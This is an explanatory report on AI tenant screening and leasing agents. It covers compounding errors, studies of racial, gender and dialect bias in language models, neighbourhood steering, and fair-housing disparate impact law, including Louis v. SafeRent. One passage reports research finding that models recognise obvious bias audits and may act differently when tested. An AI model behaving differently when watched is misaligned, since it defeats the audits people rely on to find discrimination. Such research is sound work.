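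Some people are involved, but the landlord's employees never handle a file. According to Findigs' *Every file gets the same read*, the company's own fraud and verification specialists take complex cases, and its support staff chase applicants for missing documents. If Ruth wanted to explain that the court dismissed her case, the manager she met at the viewing might have no part in the decision.

Findigs describes the arrangement differently in its legal documents. Under its *Screening Terms & Conditions* (2026), the landlord is responsible for all final decisions, and the system produces a "Recommendation". The service can also send adverse action notices and consider appeals, at the landlord's direction and under the landlord's policy. *Data integrity & visibility*, a Findigs page for renters, also states that the property manager makes the final decision. This description and the earlier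 one could both be accurate in a narrow sense if the landlord holds the legal power to decide but never uses it.

Landlords using Findigs set the required income, the minimum credit score and how many years back to look, and the software applies that policy together with a model that sorts applicants into risk tiers. It can act alone, but it is not quite an AI agent of the kind Dwelly runs, because it has less freedom than a language model deciding how to treat each person. No public source seems to document a deployed system in which a language model refuses applicants at its own discretion, without anyone confirming the decision. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since a landlord who used one would have good legal reasons not to disclose it.

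Findigs argues that automatic decisions are more consistent than those of tired staff. Its *Revenue quality, by design* reports that customers' "underwriting error rate" fell from 19.8 percent to 0.65 percent, while their approval rate rose from 49.1 to 51.4 percent. The higher approval rate is some evidence that automation doesn't have to increase refusals. The error rate is harder to interpret, because Findigs tracks whether the people it approves pay but can't do the same for those it declines, so a wrongly rejected applicant may never appear in the figures.

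Other companies leave the decision to property managers. Rent Butter, which supplies screening reports, tells renters that it makes no recommendations and that managers typically decide within one to three business days. That is slower than 3.4 hours, but it gives an applicant like Ruth more time to call the manager before being refused.

### Agents that work for renters

Renters have started to use agents too. Since August 2026, they have been able to use the listings site Apartments.com inside ChatGPT. They can describe what they want, compare buildings, message a property manager and book a tour, according to CoStar Group's *OPENAI FEATURES APARTMENTS.COM IN GPT-6 ASTRA APARTMENT-HUNTING DEMO* (2026). CoStar, which owns the site, reports that visits from ChatGPT rose by nearly 40 percent in the first month or so. In June, brightplace (2026) opened its own apartment search to AI agents,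 which can also take a renter from the first search to booking a tour.

In *AI Agents Are Changing How Renters Find Apartments*, Berger (2026) reported for GlobeSt that apartment marketers are rethinking how they present property information online as AI-driven search overtakes human web traffic. An apartment listing may now need both attractive photographs and a description that software can read.

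Neither CoStar nor brightplace advertises an agent that submits the rental application. Such an agent would probably not be hard to build, since models such as GPT-6 Astra can already navigate websites and carry out multi-step tasks. The more likely obstacles are the fee, the applicant's consent to background checks, and the risk of a wrong answer on a form the applicant must sign.

A renter's agent could help someone like Ruth, who may be with a patient when the landlord's software requests another document. The agent could reply within minutes and keep a record of every request. Widespread use of agents could also make competition among renters worse. If everyone's agent contacts fifty landlords instead of five, each landlord gets many more enquiries and has more reason to let software sort them. An agent may also serve interests other than the renter's. CoStar presents the ChatGPT service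 partly as a source of "highly engaged prospects" for the landlords who advertise on its site.

### How acting differs from scoring

A scoring tool produces one result that an applicant could, in principle, ask about. An agent makes many small decisions, most of which nobody would think of as decisions about housing. It decides which message to answer first, which viewing times to offer, how many reminders to send, and whether a blurred payslip is good enough. None of these decisions is a refusal, but an applicant offered a viewing on Thursday instead of Tuesday may find that the apartment has gone.

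An agent also uses discretion where older software followed fixed rules. Dwelly's 48-hour cutoff was crude, but an applicant could know about it and prove that they had paid in time. An agent that judges whether someone "still seems interested" can make allowances for a traveller with no phone signal, but it can also treat two applicants differently because one writes warmer emails. A landlord could check a fixed rule by reading it, but would have to compare many conversations to check an agent. If the agent's treatment of applicants differs by race or disability, that raises the problem of bias in language models, which researchers have tested separately.

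Some applicants may be refused without hearing anything. Suppose the agent asks Ruth for a second bank statement, files her reply under the wrong applicant, and keeps waiting for it. After three days it marks her application as incomplete and invites someone else. No person or program has decided to reject her, so she may get no notice and have nothing to dispute. She will probably assume that the owner preferred another applicant.

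Errors also carry forward from one step to the next. Suppose the owner requires a monthly income of two and a half times the rent, or $3,500. Ruth earns $1,650 every two weeks. Her 26 payments a year average $3,575 a month, so she qualifies. But the agent sees two payslips for the month and records $3,300. Because that is below the requirement, it asks for a co-signer. She doesn't have one, so it places her application behind two others. The manager's summary reads "income below requirement, no co-signer". Rejecting her seems reasonable to a manager who reads only the summary.

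Small error rates add up over a long process. Suppose an application involves seven steps: reading the enquiry, matching it to the right person, extracting their income, ordering the report, interpreting it, passing on the application and recording the reply. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.98⁷, or about 87 percent, so roughly 13 applications in 100 would contain at least one mistake.

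| Success rate of each step | All 7 steps succeed | All 28 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 87% | 57% |
| 99% | 93% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

The right-hand column uses the number of manual touches that Dwelly reported for a letting before it introduced agents. The table shows that an agent has to be much more reliable at each step than one step alone would suggest. The same is true of people, who also misread payslips and forget to reply, so the table alone is not an argument for keeping the old system.

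The 98 percent figure is an assumption, and vendors mostly publish results on speed, bookings and costs, not on how often each step goes wrong. Many mistakes would also be harmless, and a later step might correct others. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. With seven steps at 98 percent, the chance that an application goes through without errors could be anywhere from 86 percent, if no application ever has more than one error, to 98 percent, if the same applications go wrong at every step. The true figure is probably in between, with errors concentrated among people whose files are hard to read because they have several jobs, irregular pay or a common name. Fewer applicants would then be affected than if errors were independent, but those who were might face several errors, and might face the same ones again at the next building that uses the software.

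## Bias and error in language models given housing tasks

An AI agent that reads applicants' messages and files may treat people differently by race, sex or disability without anyone intending it. A single refusal can't reveal this, because it doesn't show how the agent would have answered someone else with the same file. Researchers send a model many requests that differ in one detail and compare the answers. In recent tests, models rated Black rental applicants slightly above white ones, yet associated African American English with worse tenants and steered some Black homebuyers toward poorer neighborhoods. Much of this apparent contradiction probably arises because the tests signal race in different ways and give the models different amounts of choice.

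### How paired tests work

Fair housing groups have long tested landlords by sending matched pairs of people to ask about the same home. In 2020, researchers ran a similar test online, sending 25,428 fictional enquiries about 8,476 apartment listings under names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or white renter. Property managers were significantly less likely to answer the Black and Hispanic names, according to J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets*. *Discrimination During Eviction Moratoria* (Arefeva, Jowers and colleagues, 2024) found that the size of this bias varied with the eviction rules in force.

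Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested language models by changing details such as the name on applications for teaching jobs. They found moderate differences by race and gender in the models' responses. Other researchers state the applicant's race outright, rewrite a renter's message in another dialect, or add that the renter has a housing voucher.

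A model can give different answers to the same request, so researchers run each version of a request many times and check whether answers differ more between groups than between identical requests. This comparison can falsely suggest bias if it uses more scores for the groups than for the identical requests. Suppose someone scores one application under six names from different groups and compares the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gap between two runs under one name. Even if the names make no difference, the first gap will average about 2.25 times the second, assuming normally distributed noise, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they found this mistake in an earlier draft, where they had read a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

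### Scoring rental applications

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 18 models on an application for a one-bedroom apartment at $1,500 a month. The applicant always earned $60,000 a year and had a credit score of 680, good references, and no missed rent or evictions in five years. Only the description of the person changed. Each model rated all 32 possible descriptions ten times, from 0 for "definitely reject" to 100 for "definitely approve". The average rating was 88.5.

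| Comparison | Difference in rating, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white | +1.62 | 1.20 to 2.04 |
| Woman instead of man | +0.72 | 0.43 to 1.02 |
| Degree instead of none | +1.22 | 0.14 to 2.29 |
| Old instead of young | −0.09 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Non-Western instead of Western citizen | −0.03 | −0.78 to 0.72 |

All 18 models rated Black applicants higher on average, and 17 rated women higher. White men without degrees received the lowest average rating, 86.6, about 3.6 points below the average for Black women with degrees.

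How much these gaps matter depends on how the landlord uses the ratings. If the landlord accepts everyone above 70, a gap of 1.62 points will rarely affect such a strong applicant. But if software ranks applicants and forwards only the best, the gap can determine which of two otherwise equal applicants is forwarded. Suppose each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2, and a Black applicant outscores an otherwise identical white applicant about 65 percent of the time. The same gap matters more when the model is more consistent. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the Black applicant scores higher about 87 percent of the time.

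In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people. When being chosen was good for the person, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time. This preference was statistically significant for rental applicants and in all other such situations except two medical ones. It was not significant when models chose which of two tenants to evict. Differences by ethnicity were tiny, and disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating each person's ethnicity but kept the names.

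*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on résumés and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Later models showed no gap or favored Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points. In mortgage decisions, Bowen, Price and colleagues found that models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants.

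The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, though. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) used hypothetical cases, including one about a schoolteacher who wanted an apartment that cost more than their income. According to Chupilkin, applicants whom the prompt described as non-white or not male already had an advantage in that test.

Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that models almost always recognize a transparent test as one. In their main experiment, they sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. They found no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. A prompt that begins by calling the applicant "a young Black woman"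 is a very transparent test, so Chupilkin's results may not apply to an ordinary file with a name at the top.

### Dialect

Applicants also reveal things about themselves through how they write. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) put each of 260 statements into four kinds of English: Standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked ten models to judge the speaker as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. They measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady", rather than collecting decisions.

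The score, *q*, is the logarithm of a word's probability after a statement in one dialect, minus the logarithm of its probability after a statement in Standard American English. The word is therefore *e*^*q* times as likely after the first statement as after the second. The averages for judgments of tenants were as follows:

| Dialect | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|
| AAVE | +0.032 (3% more likely) | −0.219 (20% less likely) |
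| Nigerian Pidgin | +0.181 (20% more likely) | +0.098 (10% more likely) |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.071 (7% less likely) | +0.159 (17% more likely) |

The effect was much larger for some individual words. AAVE made "unstable" 33 percent more likely and "shady" 23 percent more likely, while Pidgin made "corrupt" 68 percent more likely and "lazy" 67 percent. Nine of the ten models linked Pidgin with more negative words for tenants.

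Among tenants, AAVE speakers seem to be treated more harshly than Pidgin speakers, although Abdullah and Orji conclude that Pidgin speakers receive the harshest treatment overall. Pidgin made both negative and positive words more likely, and "reliable" rose more than "unreliable". Subtracting the positive score from the negative one gives 0.083 for Pidgin and 0.251 for AAVE. Pidgin was also much harder for the models to predict than standard English, so some of the odd pattern may reflect that difficulty rather than prejudice. A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

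The average effects were modest, between 1.03 and 1.51 times as large as the differences from swapping trivial facts, such as whether someone likes red or blue. A model that gives "shady" a slightly higher probability might still approve the applicant. But the study gives some reason to doubt that a model that treats stated race fairly will treat all Black applicants fairly. An agent like Dwelly's, which judges from someone's messages whether they "still seem interested" in an apartment, has many opportunities to react to dialect.

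### Recommending neighborhoods

Steering means guiding people toward or away from neighborhoods because of a characteristic such as race. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 for steering with 168,000 prompts about ten large cities. The model tended to steer Black and white people to areas where their own race was the majority, and often steered housing voucher holders to areas with less opportunity. When the prompt didn't mention race, the model's answers most resembled those it gave for white people.

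Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, extended this to seven models in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, which covered Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. Their prompt told the model to act as a real estate agent and suggest five zip codes for a homebuyer from out of state, described as Black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race. A second version added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools. A third version kept the preferences and also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. With 20 runs of each combination, every model gave 2,880 answers.

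The researchers counted how often a model recommended each zip code and compared this with the share of its residents who were of the buyer's race. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Seven models in four cities give 28 possible results for each group of buyers. The table shows how many were statistically significant, with separate counts for positive correlations (more recommendations for zip codes with a larger share of residents of the buyer's race) and negative ones.

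| Buyer | Race only | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 toward | 6 toward, 2 away | 5 toward |
| Hispanic | 5 toward, 1 away | 1 toward, 5 away | 1 toward, 4 away |
| White | 6 toward | 10 toward, 1 away | 10 toward |

When the prompt gave only the buyer's race, correlations for Black buyers ranged from 0.37 for Llama 3.1 in New York to 0.90 for Mistral Large in Los Angeles, and GPT-4o reached 0.74 for white buyers in Chicago. No model produced significant results in every city with this prompt, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 produced none. Across all three versions of the prompt taken together, four models had significant results in every city: Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1. Claude steered Black buyers most persistently, and it did so in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles even when the prompt included preferences, with correlations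 from 0.38 to 0.55.

Samad and colleagues conclude that adding preferences often increased steering. The number of significant results rose from 18 to 25, but the number showing recommendations toward areas with more residents of the buyer's own race stayed at 17. The whole increase came from recommendations away from such areas, mainly for Hispanic buyers, which could happen because a model suggests the same expensive school districts to everyone. The versions with preferences also had four times as many answers, which probably made weaker correlations easier to detect. For white buyers, the correlations alone don't show that race changed the answer, because a model may recommend the same areas when it isn't told the buyer's race.

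A direct comparison in Chicago is more convincing. Families with two small children asked for a quiet, safe area with good schools, parks and a sense of community. GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black zip codes on the South Side to Black families, often ones that scored low on the researchers' opportunity index, which was based on income, poverty and similar measures. For other families with the same wishes, they mainly recommended the North Side.

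When buyers instead gave a budget and asked for a 30-minute commute, there was little steering outside Houston. Vague wishes such as "community" probably leave more room for the model's assumptions about who wants to live where. The study covered homebuyers rather than renters, stated their race explicitly, and used models that are now old, so its correlations are a poor guide to how often a current AI leasing agent steers people.

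### Choosing from a fixed list

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested newer models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, without letting them choose where to look. Lo invented 150 renters in New York, gave the models a list of 120 real listings for each renter, and asked them to recommend five. The request included a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name, a mention of a housing voucher, or none of these.

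Of 48 comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference after correction. In the other, mentioning a voucher helped the renter by making Claude's recommendations about $28 a month cheaper. Another 105 comparisons of the income, rents and racial makeup of the recommended neighborhoods showed no significant differences.

The experiment would probably have caught a difference of more than about $350 a month, but could easily have missed one of $50. Its listings also came mostly from expensive areas, which left less room for steering. The experiment doesn't show that giving a model a fixed list prevents steering, because Lo did not test the same models with an open question, and those models are newer than the ones Samad and colleagues used. The idea is still plausible and easy to test.

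Lo also found large errors that affected everyone. The models almost always recommended listings within the renter's limits on rent, bedrooms and commute. Yet for 39 percent of the main model's direct recommendations, another listing on the same list cost less, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. The better listing was typically $900 a month cheaper. That share depends heavily on how many suitable listings the model is given, and it ranged from 18 to 51 percent in other versions of the test.

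The models responded to renters' priorities. When a renter put rent ahead of commute, instead of the reverse, the median recommended rent fell by $646, but it was still $606 above the level of the five cheapest suitable listings. Giving the models a precise rule to minimize rent and use commute only to break ties within $50 made almost no difference. Using a more expensive model did not help either.

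The length of the list mattered more. The model's five recommendations included the cheapest suitable listing 94 percent of the time when there were ten to choose from, but only 54 percent of the time when there were eighty. Lo recommends leaving such sorting to ordinary code, which does it exactly. The same applies to a landlord's explicit rules about applicants. Software can check whether Ruth's $3,575 a month exceeds $3,500 without a language model, though a model may still be needed to read her payslips.

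### When identical applications get different answers

A model can have no average bias and still treat people arbitrarily. In Lo's experiment, the gap between recommended and cheapest rents varied much more between identical requests (standard deviation about $190) than between conditions with different renter identities (about $13).

The order in which applicants are listed also affects models' choices. When Rozado asked models to choose between two people for a favorable outcome, they picked whoever came first in the prompt 57.2 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped as much as any demographic difference they measured. If an agent lists applicants by arrival time or surname, that order could affect who gets the apartment, although nobody chose it as a criterion.

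Involving more than one agent in a decision may add to bias and error, though the nearest evidence comes from hiring. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared joint decisions by two agents, one representing the employer and the other the candidate, with decisions from a single request to one model. The test used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 600 invented pairs of résumés and jobs. With GPT-5.5, the two agents passed borderline applications 26.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for the single request. With Claude, the figures were 16.1 and 6.5 percent.

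The two agents also rejected some strong candidates whom the single request accepted, so greater leniency alone doesn't explain the difference. Gao and Jiang then lowered the single request's cutoff until GPT-5.5 passed as many borderline applications with the single request as with the two agents. The single request passed 43 of these applications in all three runs, and the two agents passed 36 in all three, but only 24 applications were in both groups.

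The researchers then ran the two agents three more times on applications that had consistently passed. Of the 36 that had done so under both methods, 34 passed all three times, compared with 11 of the 20 that had done so only with two agents. This suggests that some candidates advance because of how the software divides up the work, and might not advance if it ran again. Overall, though, the two agents were about as reliable as the single request, repeating 80 percent of such decisions compared with its 85 percent.

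Screening a rental application usually takes less judgment than evaluating a résumé, so the effect may be smaller. But renters' agents already message property managers, whose software often replies. If these exchanges decide which applications go forward, Ruth could lose the apartment in one run and get it in another with the same file. A test that compares only averages by race would not detect this inconsistency.

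### Automated replies compared with staff

Automation could also remove some discrimination. In April and May 2026, the trade publication REI INK sent 195 test enquiries to US leasing teams, and every property replied. About 80 percent of the responses were automated, and nearly half of the supposed renters never heard from a person, according to REI INK's *The Bot Is Answering*.

In the 2020 experiment, property managers treated renters unequally by not answering some of them, which can't happen if software answers everyone. This is probably the best reason to expect automated replies to be fairer than replies from staff, but it is an inference, because REI INK did not compare groups of renters. A reply can also be useless or offer worse viewing times. If staff choose which renters to call after the software has replied, the discrimination may happen at that stage instead.

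Automated replies are easier to check than replies given by phone. *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, an article by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes advocacy groups asking leasing chatbots about vouchers, screening criteria and availability. Testers can repeat a conversation many times and keep the transcripts instead of relying on memory.

### From test prompts to working agents

Most experiments use short, clean files, while a real file can contain somebody else's eviction record or a payslip the software has misread. Chupilkin's applicant had no evictions and would live alone, so the experiment doesn't show how models would weigh Ruth's son or her dismissed eviction case. Bias may also be larger for borderline applicants like her, because a model has more room for judgment when the facts don't clearly favor either decision.

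Even tests that mention agents may require the model to take few actions. Morla and colleagues designed a test to measure discrimination by agents in hiring, lending and medical triage, but the model made each decision in response to a single request. It could ask for more information but never received any. They found a small effect in hiring, where applicants with names suggesting white men scored lowest. Their test doesn't show what happens when a small difference in how an agent reads one message affects its later steps.

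Instructing a model to avoid bias does not reliably prevent it. Karvonen and Marks, cited by Morla and colleagues, found that such instructions reduced disparities in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail. In the neighborhood tests, telling models to infer the buyer's priorities often reduced steering of Black buyers but had mixed results for white and Hispanic buyers. As early as 2024, *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* showed GPT-4o breaking fair housing rules and argued for systems designed to comply with them.

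Withholding information works better, though not perfectly. Removing the line that stated a person's gender reduced the share of women chosen in Rozado's test only from 56.4 to 54.1 percent, probably because the names still indicated gender. Ordinary software could remove names too, and pass on only the income figure from Ruth's payslips. But her messages will still show how she writes, and a landlord needs to know about a voucher that pays part of the rent.

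A vendor could find out much more by testing its own product. It could send matched applicants, including some with borderline incomes and messy records, through every step from first message to final decision. It would need to repeat each application to measure inconsistency as well as bias, and rerun the tests whenever it changed the model.

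## How a screening system is shown to discriminate

A landlord's software can approve white applicants more often than Black applicants without breaking the law. HUD's disparate impact regulation uses a three-step test to decide when such a gap is illegal. The test works fairly well for a score with a fixed cutoff but is harder to apply to an AI agent that evaluates applicants case by case.

### The three-step test

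The regulation, 24 CFR 100.500, divides the burden of proof between the two sides:

1. The plaintiff must prove that a practice has caused, or will predictably cause, disproportionate harm to a protected class.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, such as collecting the rent.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

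The plaintiff must name a practice and show that it caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove a motive. If a building accepts fewer Black applicants only because fewer of them earn enough to afford it, a lawsuit over its eviction rule would fail, because that rule did not cause the gap.

The burden of proof matters a great deal because landlords have no payment records for the people they refuse, and this gap hurts whichever side has to prove its case. A landlord who has to justify the rule needs evidence, not just a guess, that low scores mean unpaid rent. If the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative would work, evidence is hard to find because the landlord has probably never tried it.

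### The 2015 Supreme Court decision

The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act by five votes to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. Texas distributed federal tax credits for building low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit argued that the state kept the region segregated by approving too many projects in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied partly on the act's ban on making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race, which he read as covering an action's results as well as its motive.

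The opinion also set limits. A racial imbalance alone is not enough. The plaintiff must identify a policy and show that it caused the imbalance, and judges should check this early in a case. Defendants must have a chance to explain what valid interest the policy serves, because the law is meant to remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". Kennedy worried that, without these limits, defendants would adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits, which would raise constitutional problems. He added that a one-time decision, such as where to put a single building, may not be a policy.

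The nonprofit eventually lost the case because of these limits. In 2016, the trial court ruled that the nonprofit had objected to the state's use of discretion in general, without isolating the specific practice that caused the disparity. The nonprofit lost again in 2019, in a lawsuit over apartment companies near Dallas that turned away voucher holders. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the nonprofit had not adequately alleged that the companies' policy caused the racial disparity. So even a blanket refusal of vouchers can survive a lawsuit without anyone examining the landlord's reasons.

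In 2020, HUD tried to write the limits into its regulation. The new rule would have required plaintiffs to allege from the start that a practice was arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary. It would also have created a defense for practices meant to predict an outcome, as most screening scores are. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD reinstated the 2013 version, which contains the three steps above.

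### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company owns 300 apartments that rent for $1,500 a month, and it approves voucher holders only if their screening score reaches a cutoff. Each voucher covers $1,100 of the rent, so the tenant pays $400. In one year, 1,000 white and 500 Black voucher holders apply. The company approves 700 of the white applicants (70 percent) and 260 of the Black applicants (52 percent).

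**Does the cutoff cause disproportionate harm?** Black applicants pass about three quarters as often as white applicants (52 / 70 = 0.74). People often treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of discrimination. That benchmark comes from federal guidelines on hiring, and HUD's regulation contains no numerical threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the hiring guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

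The ratio of approval rates can also mislead when most applicants are approved. If a rule approved 97 percent of white applicants and 91 percent of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.94, even though the rule would refuse Black applicants three times as often.

A court would also want to know whether the gap could be due to chance. The overall approval rate is 64 percent. If the cutoff affected both groups equally, the difference between their approval rates would have a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)), or about 2.6 percentage points. The 18-point gap is nearly seven times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation. With the same approval rates but only 50 white and 25 Black applicants, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Ruth's building has only three units, so it will probably never have enough applicants for anyone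 to prove a disparity from its records alone. A plaintiff would need the screening company's data from many landlords.

**Is the cutoff necessary?** The company argues that it needs tenants who pay. Suppose it can show that voucher holders who pass the cutoff miss 4 percent of their own share of the rent, and that those who fail it would miss 10 percent. The score then predicts something useful, but mainly about the tenant's $400 share, since the voucher covers the other $1,100 whatever the tenant's credit history. The difference between the two groups is 6 percent of $400, or $24 a month per tenant. If tenants paid the whole $1,500 themselves, it would be $90.

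The company could reasonably reply that it has more than $400 at stake, because if it evicts a tenant for not paying their share, it also loses the voucher payments while the apartment is empty. Humphries and colleagues' estimates imply that an eviction costs a landlord four to five months' rent, which is $6,000 to $7,500 here. If applicants below the cutoff were two percentage points more likely to be evicted each year, this would add $10 to $12.50 a month to the $24. The company's financial interest in credit history would still be little more than a third of what it would be without the voucher.

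A court might decide that this is too small to make the cutoff necessary. Suppose, though, that the company persuades the court.

**Is there a less discriminatory alternative?** The plaintiff proposes that the company ignore voucher holders' scores and instead check their bank statements to see whether they can afford $400 and have paid their rent over the past year. The table compares this proposal with the current cutoff, a lower cutoff and no financial check.

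| Rule | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio | Missed rent per tenant per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current cutoff | 70% | 52% | 0.74 | $16.00 |
| Lower cutoff | 80% | 66% | 0.83 | $18.40 |
| Bank statement check | 84% | 76% | 0.90 | $20.00 |
| No financial check | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | $24.60 |

The second row assumes that the 170 extra people the lower cutoff admits would miss 8 percent of their share. The third assumes that tenants who pass the bank statement check miss 5 percent. The last row is the average for all 1,500 applicants.

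The bank statement check reduces the gap from 18 points to 8. It costs the company $4 more per tenant each month. Even if voucher holders filled all 300 apartments, the extra cost would be $1,200 a month out of $450,000 in rent.

Whether the plaintiff wins may depend on how well the alternative has to work. In 2013, HUD declined to require that an alternative be "equally effective". The blocked 2020 version would have required this, and would also have ruled out alternatives with materially greater costs. Under the 2013 approach, an extra $4 probably wouldn't justify keeping the cutoff. Under the 2020 approach, the company could argue that an alternative that collects even slightly less rent is not equally effective.

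For these tenants, using the score cutoff instead of approving everyone would save the company only $8.60 a month per tenant, not counting eviction costs.

In a real case, the 10 percent would be the hardest figure to find. The plaintiff might use payment records from a landlord with looser rules, but that landlord's tenants could differ in other ways. The effect of an alternative on approval rates would be much easier to measure, because a screening company can rerun last year's applications under hundreds of different rules. The company therefore has little excuse for never having tested alternatives.

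### Louis v. SafeRent

The best-known lawsuit over screening scores and vouchers began in 2021, when a management company refused to rent an apartment in Massachusetts to Mary Louis, a Black security guard with a voucher that would pay part of the rent. SafeRent Solutions, a screening company, had given her a score of 324, and the management company required at least 443. Louis sent evidence that she had paid her rent on time for about 16 years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

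Louis's credit was poor, but SafeRent's own score, which drew on credit history and other records, decided her application. The report did not explain how SafeRent had calculated that score. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights instead describes the problem as a low credit score, and records that Louis had to move somewhere more expensive.

In 2022, Louis and other plaintiffs sued SafeRent and the management company. They argued that the score counted debts unrelated to rent and ignored the voucher. They also argued that it disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic renters because their credit scores are lower on average. The Fair Housing Act does not make voucher holders a protected class, so the federal claim had to be about race. Massachusetts law does forbid discriminating against people because they receive housing subsidies, which gave the plaintiffs a more direct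 claim.

In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley dismissed part of the case but let the main discrimination claims continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Kelley therefore decided that the plaintiffs had described a plausible case of disparate impact, but did not decide whether the score discriminated. HUD (2024) cited the ruling in its tenant screening guidance as support for holding screening companies liable, but noted that a court had found such liability unproven in the CoreLogic case.

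SafeRent settled before a trial, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million, nearly half of it to the plaintiffs' lawyers. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores, or recommendations based on them, for applicants using vouchers unless an outside body had validated the score. It could still supply the underlying records. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing and maintained that its scores were lawful.

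The settlement doesn't establish that the score was discriminatory, that it failed to predict unpaid rent, or that a better alternative existed. No court considered SafeRent's justification or compared its score with another rule. Other screening companies can keep scoring voucher holders, and other judges can disagree with the 2023 ruling. SafeRent may have settled because the score was hard to defend, or because a trial would have cost more than changing a product for one group of applicants. But the terms are useful to future plaintiffs because they show a large screening company was willing to operate without scoring voucher holders.

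Final approval of the settlement came three and a half years after the refusal. By then Louis was living in another apartment that cost about $200 a month more.

### HUD's plan to delete its regulation

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting the three-step regulation. The deletion was described as already complete in some headlines, including Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). In August, HUD issued a supplemental notice extending the plan to its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. The 60-day comment period ended in October. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the regulation is still in force.

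HUD had already stopped giving such cases priority in September 2025, when it announced that it would concentrate on intentional discrimination. American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance* quotes a memo that lists "screening for felony convictions" among the subjects of earlier enforcement that HUD considered "novel and tenuous". HUD also revoked guidance that it considered inconsistent with the act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

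HUD has probably withdrawn its April 2024 guidance on tenant screening. NCLC (2026) reports that HUD withdrew documents that gave guidance on disparate impact or mentioned it, and the screening guidance relies on the doctrine throughout. The guidance warned landlords that imprecise or overbroad criteria could exclude people unjustifiably, and that AI could hide the reasons for a refusal from both landlords and applicants. It also stated that the Fair Housing Act applies "regardless of what technology is used". Withdrawing the guidance would make the law harder for landlords and applicants to understand, but would not change it, because the guidance never bound the courts.

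HUD's main argument for deleting the regulation is that courts should interpret the act. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD concludes that its regulation no longer carries special weight and adds that the regulation has fallen behind the case law. HUD also cites an April 2025 executive order that directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, on the ground that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes".

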